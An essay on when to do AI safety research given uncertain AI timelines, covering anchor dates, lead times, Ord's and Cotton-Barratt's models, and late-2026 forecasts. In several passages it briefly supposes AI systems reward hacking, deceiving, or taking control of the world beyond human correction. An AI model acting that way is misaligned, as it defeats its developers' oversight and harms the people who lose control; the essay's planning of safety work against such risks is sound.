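# Timing AI safety research to the arrival of AI risks, and differential technological development

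## Planning research against an uncertain arrival date

AI safety researchers and funders must choose which work to do now, which to leave for later and which to leave to AI systems, without knowing when the systems that make the work necessary will arrive. A related idea, differential technological development, is to speed up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it, so that the protective technologies arrive first.

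Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause catastrophe, for example by building graders that catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task its developers intended. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, for example by finding a training method that gets a stronger model out of the same chips. Such a training method is still worth having if it arrives two years late, but a safety method that late may not be.

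Some harms from AI would take away people's ability to correct them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes a definition of AI takeover by Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center. Under this definition, AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would have about as much success as one person fighting the US military. If someone found a reliable way to train obedient AI a month after such a takeover, no human could use it. When a harm leaves people in charge, late research keeps some of its value because it can still prevent the next case.

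### Choosing the event to be ready for

A planner schedules research by counting back from an anchor date, the uncertain date of the event that the research must be ready for. The planner schedules research threads, which are lines of research whose steps build on one another and which somebody can start, delay or hand over as a unit. A thread's lead time is the time from the start of the work until it has an effect, including any time needed to put the results into use. If two years of experiments yield a way of detecting deception in a model, and AI companies then need another year to build it into their training, the lead time is three years.

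People who ask how long we have often mean different events. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes three dates: when a system with given capabilities exists, when some effect occurs in the physical world, and the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

It is easiest to tie a research plan to a calendar year, because grants and doctorates run in years. But a safety method doesn't gain or lose value just because 2029 ends. The year stands in for an event expected around then, and a plan tied to the year doesn't adjust when the forecast of that event changes.

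The automation of AI research is closer to a real deadline, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two thresholds for it. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the stronger threshold, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. AI systems would largely be designing their successors from then on, so methods for checking an AI researcher's work need to be ready by this second threshold.

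Research on preventing AI takeover is most naturally timed to the arrival of AI able to take control. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord plans around the arrival of "transformative AI", which Ord defines as AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically, or to take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals departed from what people intended). Ord chooses this point because most plans need to produce results before it, and plans that mature later would probably face heavy disruption. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord called it "the deadline for alignment".

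AI could become able to take control without doing so, though, so the two events have different odds. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance, if nobody slows development, that superintelligence (AI better than people at nearly everything) could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he puts the chance of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10%. The first figure is the relevant one for a planner who wants to be ready before AI could take over.

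A first severe misuse, such as a small group making a pathogen with an AI model's help, could come well before either of these, because the AI would only have to give useful help, not run a laboratory alone. The model might also be a cheap one that anyone can download, in which case the anchor date depends on when capabilities spread as well as when they first appear. Because misuse can recur, a safeguard that comes too late for the first attack may still stop a later one.

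A thread can therefore be late for one event and in time for another. Suppose a team starts the three-year thread on detecting deception in January 2027, so that it takes effect in January 2030. If AI research becomes fully automated in mid-2028 and AI able to take control arrives in 2032, the work takes effect a year and a half after the first event and two years before the second.

People disagree about whether those two events could be four years apart. Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to superintelligence, because its owners would use it to build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with longer forecasts usually reject this step, because AI might master AI research and still lack data from other fields, which faster AI research would not supply. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but does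 not claim to have settled the question. In the Wiblin interview, Ord described a further lag between a system having extraordinary intelligence and having enough experience to do a senior job well. He guessed that this could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If all these gaps are short, a thread that is ready too late for the automation of AI research will also be too late for nearly everything after it, and the choice between the two anchors hardly matters.

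Research that is finished in time may still not be enough. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Work on graders could therefore be enough at one anchor date but not at a later one, even if it is finished years ahead.

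Of these events, only the calendar year has a clear boundary. Ord compares human-level AI to a cloud that hikers see on a mountain. From the valley, they can sensibly plan for low visibility inside it, but once the haze thickens around them, they can disagree about whether they have entered it yet. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes a stronger claim about employment: no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everybody out of work. If that is right, counting back from a lab result would be a poor way to plan for mass unemployment.

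### Timelines and lead times

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive, including the possibility that it never does. People often summarize it by the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. For planning research, the probability that this AI has not arrived by a given date is more useful, because it is also the probability that work taking effect on that date will be in time.

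The figures in this table are invented for illustration. One forecaster thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening each year if it has not already happened. Another puts the yearly chance at 5%. The last row is for someone who finds both views equally credible.

| Timeline | Median arrival | Not yet after 2 years | Not yet after 5 years | Not yet after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | about 3 years | 64% | 33% | 11% |
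| 5% a year | about 13½ years | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| Even mixture | about 6 years | 77% | 55% | 35% |

If the event has a 20% chance of arriving each year, it has a 0.8 chance of not arriving in a given year, so the chance of two years without it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The mixture is the average of the two rows above it.

S(t) is the chance that the event has not happened after t years. A thread that starts d years from now and has a lead time of L years is in time with probability S(d + L). On the mixed timeline, a five-year thread has a 55% chance of being in time if it starts today and a 35% chance if it starts in five years. A two-year thread can wait three years and still have the same 55% chance.

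Lead times are uncertain too, and using only the average lead time can be misleading. Suppose a thread is equally likely to take two years or ten. Under the mixed timeline, its chance of being in time is 77% if it takes two years and 35% if it takes ten, which averages to 56%. Using the average lead time of six years instead gives only 50%. The calculation also assumes that the lead time is independent of the arrival date, which is doubtful because AI good enough to bring the date forward might also speed up the research.

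The distribution changes as years pass without the event. Someone who holds the mixed timeline should start with a 55% chance that the first five years will be uneventful. If they are, that person should raise the chance of another five uneventful years to 64%, because the quiet years are evidence against the 20% view.

Real timelines have a similar long tail. Ord describes the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave, before the group's November update, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its middle 80% ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also divides it by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On those numbers, work that takes effect by January 2029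 has a 72% chance of being in time, and work that takes effect by January 2033 has a 37% chance. Neither figure can be worked out from the median alone, which is part of why Ord argues for planning with broad timelines.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts from the second half of 2026 differ by more than a decade, partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects AI to develop more slowly. Christiano opened the Toronto lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and EconoTimes reported his estimate in *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

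| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Patel |
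| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | The same intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10% in one year; near 50% in three years if AI labs take no proactive steps | EconoTimes |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | Wiblin |

In this debate, an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, over many rounds. Erdil's one in five chance of a very fast course before 2029 is compatible with a median of 2040 for automating everything, because the two figures are for different events. Likewise, the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 puts each author's median for automated AI research in that year, but does not imply that AI will have taken control by then.

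Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's three-year figure assumes that the labs fail to act. A planner who expects governments or companies to hold AI back should set the anchor date later than these forecasts.

The forecasts have also moved quickly. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher, the more demanding milestone, before 2029. By November the whole group had settled on 2027, mainly because of a report by the evaluation organisation METR on how fast research at Anthropic was accelerating. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model forecast had put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up that large below 4%.

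Not everyone followed, and Tadepalli thinks people are revising their timelines too fast. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Given this uncertainty, he considers a plan bad if it assumes that more time than that will be available, or if it assumes that the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

Early writers on the timing of safety research planned for much later dates. In 2014 the median expert forecast for human-level AI was about 2040 to 2050, 26 to 36 years away. Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant 10 to 20 years, a span that many defenders of "long" timelines now give. Erdil's median of 2040 falls at the early end of the 2014 range, though "full automation" and "human-level AI" are not quite the same event. But less time is left. A fifteen-year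 research programme begun in 2014 would have finished in 2029, more than a decade before the expert median, while one begun in December 2026 would finish after Erdil's median.

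## Why the same work is worth more at some times than at others

Even a research thread that is sure to finish in time can be worth more in one year than in another. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gave five reasons why this is so for work on risks that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Nearsightedness favours waiting, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth favour starting early.

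### Nearsightedness

Nearsightedness means that the further off a risk is, the less we know about what will help against it. Ord imagines someone who works for a decade on making self-improving AI safer. It might turn out that AI wasn't the biggest risk, or that self-improvement wasn't the part of AI to worry about. Mainstream AI researchers might have solved the problem anyway, or regulation might have mattered more than technical work. Nobody could blame this person for failing to foresee any of this, but someone who did the same work later would have known better where to aim it and would probably have had better tools.

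Developments since 2014 are good examples. Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* that large language models and transformers, the network design behind them, did not exist nine years before he wrote it. He also told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that today's models have an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage because they reason in human language, which researchers can read. Nobody planning research in 2014 could have counted on this advantage.

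*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly a funder should spend money on preparing for AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. One of the model's inputs is how fast research goes out of date. Cook, who chose the inputs, guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. Even at 30%, most of that research would be wasted. Cook reports thinking about some of the inputs for only five minutes, so the range is little more than an intuition.

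### Course setting, self-improvement and serial depth

Course setting means finding out that an effort is going in the wrong direction and changing it. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it would do better with people who could work on several. If it trained ten people a year for 20 years, 180 people would get the better training if the change came after two years, but only 50 would if it came after 15. Ord counted the 2014 paper as course setting.

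Self-improvement covers anything that makes a person or organisation lastingly better at its work for little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or a lower risk that the organisation collapses. Its value depends on how long there is to use it. Suppose a researcher could spend a year on training and be 25% more productive afterwards. With 20 years left, the researcher would get 19 × 1.25 = 23.75 years' worth of work done instead of 20. With five years left, the researcher would break even, and with three, would lose half a year's work.

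Serial depth is the number and length of research steps that must be done one after another. However many builders there are, they can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth is up. Similarly, ten six-month experiments take five years if each depends on the last, but independent ones could all run in the final six months. Ord refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about why adding programmers to a late software project doesn't get it back on schedule.

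Ord was least sure of this factor. Clearly nobody should leave all the research until the last year, but the business examples Ord knew of involved lead times of a couple of years at most. That would justify starting in 2038 for a 2040 deadline, not in 2014. Nate Soares later gave serial research a much larger role in a model of AI alignment. The importance of serial research depends on whether the safety problem is more like one deep proof or a long list of separate fixes, and in 2014 nobody had much evidence either way.

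### An hour of recruiting against an hour of research

Growth means using labour or money now to have more later. Money invested at a few percent above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can produce a much larger gain, because recruits can recruit others. Ord thought an extra hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred extra hours of labour later.

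Suppose an hour of recruiting brings in one hour of new labour, which then grows by a fixed percentage each year because some of it goes into further recruiting. At a growth rate g, the original hour becomes (1 + g)^T hours after T years. The table shows how many research hours are available at the end, to compare with the single hour the recruiter could have spent on research at that date instead. The 3% column is for someone who invests an hour's pay.

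| Years until the research is needed | 3% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 10.8 | 95 |

So a hundred hours requires growth of about 20% a year for 25 years, or about 14% a year for 35.

AI safety has grown about that fast. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of full-time workers in technical AI safety grew by 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. The true rate may be higher, because the analysis assumes that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the year it was founded, which inflates the early figures. One commenter who was around in 2015 guesses that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI. Growth from 30 people to the 604 counted in 2025 would be about 35% a year.

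These figures don't show how much of the growth came from recruiting. Some of those people would surely have joined anyway once AI became impressive, so they shouldn't be counted as a result of recruiting.

A hundred hours of work may also achieve much less than a hundred times what one hour would. In the model with Corlouer, Cook guessed that doubling a year's research spending makes research go only 1.23 times as fast. If so, a hundred times the spending makes it go only about four times as fast. Ord also expected growth to level off once the people most naturally interested had joined, and warned that growing too quickly could dilute a movement, change its values or make it more likely to collapse.

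### Flexible resources first, specific research later

Ord concluded from these five factors that people trying to reduce existential risk should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, then turn to research on specific risks in the decades after that. Money, political influence and committed people come first because they can be directed to whatever turns out to matter most. The best career advice might also change over time, from movement building to gathering flexible resources and eventually to specialist technical work.

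Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If both estimates are relative to later research, an hour of growth work in 2014 was worth over a hundred hours of specific research that year. Ord gave no calculation for either number and asked for quantitative models.

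The ordering depends on an assumption about when the risks from AI will arrive. Ord took the forecast of 2040 to 2050 from a survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016) later described in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median was 2040 for all the experts and 2050 for leading AI researchers. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI lay some 25 to 35 years off. That doesn't quite follow, since a median of 2040 leaves half the probability before 2040. Owen Cotton-Barratt's reply to Ord discussed what to do about the possibility of earlier dates.

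Influence is also hard to store up, probably harder than money or trained people. Cook and Corlouer assume that influence over AI developers has a half-life of about 2.8 years, because the companies that listen to you may fall behind others that don't. After ten years, only about 8% would be left. Cook guesses that 1% to 30% of research on language models survives 28 years, which implies a half-life of 4 to 16 years. If these guesses are roughly right, somebody who wanted to affect a company's decisions in 2027 shouldn't have started with the leading companies of 2014.

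### Research as a way to grow

Replying to Ord in July 2014, one reader doubted that a movement could put off research and still grow. The reader argued that interesting research draws in people who want to do research, while talking about doing it attracts people who like to talk. The reader also argued that doing research teaches things that planning can't, and compared it to agile software development, in which programmers try something, see how it works and then decide where to go next. Lastly, a movement that saves its research for later might disband or lose interest before doing it.

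Ord had already accepted part of this. He sees a place for early specialist research that shows whether a risk is credible or which parts of it to focus on, and for research that gives the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. He also notes that a movement is hard to sustain if everything stays abstract for long. But he values such research for its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth, not for solving the eventual problem.

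An early project can be judged by whether it would show people which problems to worry about or draw more researchers into the field. An experiment in 2014 on whether trained systems exploit mistakes in their reward could pass this test, because people would learn from a clear result whether to worry about reward hacking, and a few machine learning researchers might be persuaded to join. A detailed scheme for containing a superintelligence would have been less likely to pass, because nobody could guess the superintelligence's design. However, it is difficult to predict which papers will attract people.

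The reader's point about disbanding is harder to answer. Ord's calculation assumes that the labour built up in the first decade will still be available and willing to do safety research in the third. If 5% of it left each year, annual growth would fall from 20% to about 14%, and the 95 hours in the table would fall to about 26.

Direct research and growth also overlap more than the plan suggests, because hiring ten people to do experiments also recruits them to the field. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that direct work aimed at an early arrival of AI builds a research community, which can move on to other problems if AI takes longer.

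### The decade after 2014

People still disagree about whether the risk was nearer than Ord assumed. Ord's median estimate for transformative AI is now 2038, which is 24 years after the paper and very close to its premise. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, only 13 years after the paper.

If the AI Futures Project is right, an hour of recruiting in 2014 had 13 years to grow instead of 25. At 20% a year, it would have become about 11 hours of research instead of 95. That is still a good return, so a nearer date doesn't overturn the advice to recruit in 2014. It is a bigger problem for the rest of the schedule. A decade devoted mostly to growth would have ended in 2024, leaving three years for the specific research that Ord expected to take decades. That would be too little time to finish any line of research with more than three years of steps that had to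 be done in sequence.

Much of today's safety research also couldn't begin until the systems it studies existed. Only five of the 70 technical organisations listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* date from 2014 or earlier. The largest named specialities in the list are the safety of language models and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The oldest organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is listed as a technical research group until 2024 and as an advocacy group after that. This change closely resembles the case Ord imagines, in which a researcher finds out late that regulation mattered more. But the institute's earlier research wasn't necessarily worthless, since it may have drawn others into the field.

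The growth that did happen came partly from outside the movement. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes began to pay for work that had depended on a single donor. The same analysis finds that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Presumably AI companies and universities paid for much of that work. A philanthropist who had saved money for interpretability since 2014 would at least have found that it was already getting plenty of attention.

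Ord has since given examples of slow-growing projects that succeeded. Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give to effective charities, has more than 10,000 members. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These successes are impressive cases of compounding, but a fair estimate of its effect would also have to include the organisations that folded.

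In January 2026 Toby Tremlett reintroduced Ord's paper to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Tremlett polled them on whether the movement should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. A member posting as Mjreard hesitated to second-guess what looked like a success, but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. Mjreard also said that something had several times drained people and resources from projects that were growing well. Ulf Graf thought it might have been worth investing in growth as the School for Moral Ambition does, and said the school had got Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre's answer was based mainly on a belief that people with short timelines dominate the discussion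 too much.

This evidence is thin, because none of the three tried to estimate what more recruits or more research would have achieved, and most readers of a movement's forum are there because the movement grew. A more sceptical commenter on *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* had seen no strong evidence that the movement's direct work had reduced existential risk from AI. The commenter also suspected that the Pope and the United Nations might have issued their warnings about AI anyway, given recent progress and decades of films about dangerous machines. If so, research and advocacy have both achieved less than their supporters think.

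Growth was probably the better use of most people's time in 2014, when there was little to experiment on. The case for it weakened from about 2020, when researchers had capable language models to study. Much of the nearsightedness had gone by then, but anyone following the paper literally would have kept putting growth first for another four years.

### What changes as the date approaches

The five factors don't all fade at the same rate. The table below compares someone 25 years from the anchor date with someone three years from it, using the invented training example and the 20% growth rate from above.

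| Factor | 25 years left | 3 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Specific research may well miss its target | Researchers can probably study close relatives of the dangerous system |
| Course setting | Can redirect decades of work by a small field | Can redirect three years of work by a much larger one |
| Self-improvement | A year's training gains five years' worth of work | The same training loses half a year's worth |
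| Growth | An hour of recruiting becomes 95 hours | An hour becomes 1.7 hours at best |
| Serial depth | Most threads can wait | Threads longer than three years can't finish |

Nearsightedness may not decrease steadily. Wiblin reports Ord's view that the most advanced AI may need further conceptual breakthroughs. If one of these replaced today's language models two years before the anchor date, much research that had been well targeted would suddenly be focused on the wrong kind of system.

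Course setting keeps more of its value than the shrinking time would suggest, because a better choice of direction now affects far more work per year than it did in 2014. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts roughly 1,100 technical and non-technical people. Over three years, that many people do about 3,300 person-years of work, which would take thirty people more than a century. However, large efforts are also harder to redirect.

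For growth, the figure of 1.7 hours is too high because it ignores training. If it takes a year to find a recruit and two more to train one, a recruiter who starts three years before the date adds nothing to the research that is finished by then. Serial depth has a sharper cut-off. A thread with five years of sequential steps can start as late as five years before the date, but a month later is too late. Since nobody knows the date, people have to start such threads earlier than they would if they knew it.

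Some of the quantitative models that Ord asked for now exist, and their recommendations shift from saving to spending much as Ord's factors suggest. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* models a philanthropist who can pay for research now or invest the money and pay for more research later. If AGI is very unlikely this decade, the philanthropist should invest everything. Once the median date for AGI is within a few decades, the best strategy is to spend about 3% of capital a year.

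Cook and Corlouer recommend spending much faster than the actual rate, which they put at no more than 3% of capital a year. In their model, the best average rate for the rest of the 2020s, for a safety problem of medium difficulty, was about 30% a year if the median arrival date was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, many of them guesses, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

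A second version of their model is closer to Ord's question. In it, a funder has a growing stock of skills, people and trust, and can convert it into direct safety work that soon goes stale. If the median arrival date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the funder should at first convert at most about 3% of the stock a year. If the median is 2030, the initial rate should be 5% to 10%. This supports building up the stock first when AGI is far away. But Cook and Corlouer used a distribution of arrival dates that gives almost no chance of AGI in the first few years, and they acknowledge that giving it some chance would raise early spending.

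In 2026, forecasters disagree about those few years. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. On those odds, there is still time to found organisations and start new fields. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's forecast should expect most such projects to come too late, and should put nearly all their effort into research they can finish within a year or two.

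## Weighing early arrival against late arrival

Anyone who takes both Ord's forecast and the AI Futures Project's seriously has to divide effort between preparing for AI to arrive soon and for it to arrive late. The value of preparing for a date is the probability that AI arrives then multiplied by the leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives then. The less likely date may therefore deserve more of the effort, if the same work would do much more good if AI arrived then.

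In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared early and late arrival when almost everyone thought late arrival much more likely. "Soon" meant that roughly human-level general AI would arrive within 20 years, by 2035, and "late" meant in the 50 years after that. Cotton-Barratt ignored later dates because work done in 2015 would probably matter less by then.

### The value of a little more work

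Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Suppose the problem is equally likely to need between 10 and 100 researcher-years, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then raises the chance of success by a third. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 also raises it by a third, but takes a hundred times as much additional work. When the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude like this, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. The benefit of one more researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the total, so it raises the chance of success ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.

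If AI comes soon, people will have done less work on its safety by then, so each extra year of work will be worth more. Also, only today's researchers can prepare for an early arrival, whereas many people who haven't yet joined the field will be able to prepare for a late one.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of extra work on a scenario is p × n / r. Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant work done now will turn out to be (which allows for nearsightedness), and r is all the relevant work that people will have done by the time AI arrives. Dividing the value for early arrival by the value for late arrival gives:

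value(soon) / value(late) = p(soon)/p(late) × n(soon)/n(late) × r(late)/r(soon)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that the late scenario would get 10 times as much work in total. Since 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, extra work aimed at early arrival was, by these estimates, worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at late arrival.

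The ratio falls as people switch to the early scenario, because r(soon) grows. With the other two estimates at their medians, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when the late scenario gets three times as much work as the early one. But today's researchers may not be able to bring the totals that close together. Suppose the early scenario would get one unit of relevant work and the late one ten, of which today's researchers would do only one. If they moved that unit to the early scenario, it would count as 1.5 units. The totals would then be 2.5 and 9, and the ratio would still be 0.22 × 1.5 × 9/2.5 = 1.2. On these numbers, everyone doing direct research today should aim it at early arrival and leave the late scenario to their successors.

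### When work attracts more work

That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model instead assumes that existing work attracts more, so the total work on each scenario grows exponentially. In that model, adding 1% to all the work done so far on a scenario keeps the total 1% higher than it would otherwise have been until AI arrives.

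With logarithmic returns, increasing total work by 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is large or small, so the arrival date no longer matters. The value of a unit of work depends on its size relative to h, the amount of past work on that scenario. The ratio becomes p(soon)/p(late) × h(late)/h(soon). The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on late arrival as on early arrival, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work aimed at late arrival is then about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

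Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The growth model favours late arrival too much, because it lets the field grow exponentially until AI arrives, whereas real fields level off. It also treats work on the two scenarios as separate, although a researcher who joins to prepare for 2030 can go on to prepare for 2050.

The two results are easier to reconcile if people do different work for different arrival dates. Cotton-Barratt concluded that work aimed at late arrival is useful mainly for attracting attention and further work, and that people should choose it with that in mind. This agrees with Ord's advice a year earlier to put growth before specific research, but only for late arrival. For early arrival, recruiting takes too long to help, so direct research is the better choice.

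### How far the estimates move the answer

The researchers disagreed widely. The table shows the ratio when one estimate is set to the lowest or highest value anyone gave and the others stay at the median. A ratio above 1 favours early arrival.

| Estimate changed | Ratio for direct work | Ratio for growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Early arrival 0.17 times as likely as late | 2.6 | 0.51 |
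| Early arrival 1.7 times as likely as late | 26 | 5.1 |
| Present work half as relevant to early arrival | 1.1 | not used |
| Present work 3 times as relevant to early arrival | 6.6 | not used |
| Late arrival gets 1.4 times as much total work | 0.46 | not used |
| Late arrival gets 30 times as much total work | 9.9 | not used |
| Equal past work on each | not used | 0.22 |
| 10 times as much past work on late arrival | not used | 2.2 |

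One person's estimate is enough to reverse the conclusion of either model. For direct work, combining all the lowest estimates gives a ratio of 0.12 and combining all the highest gives 153, though probably nobody held all the lowest or all the highest views.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort. If it rose with the square root instead, a tenfold difference in total work would change the value of a little extra work by a factor of only √10. The median ratio would then be 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, making the two kinds of work equally valuable. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that they are of broadly similar value. An unusually good opportunity for work aimed at one date will therefore often be worth more than an ordinary one aimed at the other, whichever date is more likely.

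Cotton-Barratt's estimates are eleven years old, but Ord's current figures give a similar answer for a much shorter period. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, early arrival is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times as likely as later arrival. Technical AI safety has grown by an average of 21% a year since 2010. If that continues, the total work ever done will be 1.21^10 = 6.7 times as large after ten more years. Keeping the factor of 1.5 for relevance, direct work aimed at the next five years is worth 0.25 × 1.5 × 6.7 = 2.5 times as much as work aimed at a date ten years later.

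Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028, which raises the probability ratio further, to between 0.5 and 1.9. But with only a year left, most research started now wouldn't be ready in time, so its relevance to that date could be far below 1. This can make a very early date a poor target for a particular project, even if the date is likely and neglected.

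### What a good outcome is worth on each date

In Cotton-Barratt's model, preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. The research group Forethought dropped this assumption in January 2026, when it compared the leverage of three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

If full automation comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably build transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. By 2035, governments and businesses would have had a decade to get used to AI, and China might well be ahead. By 2045, the United States and China would be about equally likely to lead. Forethought also expects AI to improve more slowly after the later dates, because if each improvement is hard to make, the automation of research comes later and progress after it is slower too.

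Forethought separates two ways of doing good. People can make an AI takeover less likely, or they can make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. The value of each depends on how well the other goes:

- The value of preventing takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover.
- The value of improving the future is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

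Two researchers estimated the value of a future without takeover by considering four conditions for something close to the best possible future. Each cell below gives the first researcher's estimate, then the second's. Each chance is conditional on no takeover and on the world having met the conditions in the rows above.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
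| No other global catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well and bargain successfully | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| All four | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

The two researchers differ about fourfold or fivefold on how good the future will be, but this hardly affects the comparison between dates. Dividing 27% by 21% makes the future worth about 30% more on the middle date than on the early one, and the second researcher's figures make it worth about 50% more. (For 2045, Forethought gives the first researcher's product as 14%, but the four chances multiply to 16%.)

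The first row shows why the middle date has the lowest total risk. For 2027, the first researcher put the chance that China would gain an overwhelming lead at about 10%, and the chance of extreme concentration of power in that case at about half. The United States had an 85% chance of such a lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gained one. The total risk is therefore 5% + 19% = 24%. By 2045 the American risk falls to about 2%, because the country is less likely to lead and better prepared to resist a coup, but the Chinese risk rises to 25%. For the middle date, the two risks add up to about 20%.

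Someone might be able to cut the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point if AI research became fully automated in 2035. The estimates imply that this person should focus on 2027 instead only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points if automation came then. Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start direct work at once can plausibly do this. If automation comes early, few others will have done anything about the risk, and skilled people will be scarcer than money.

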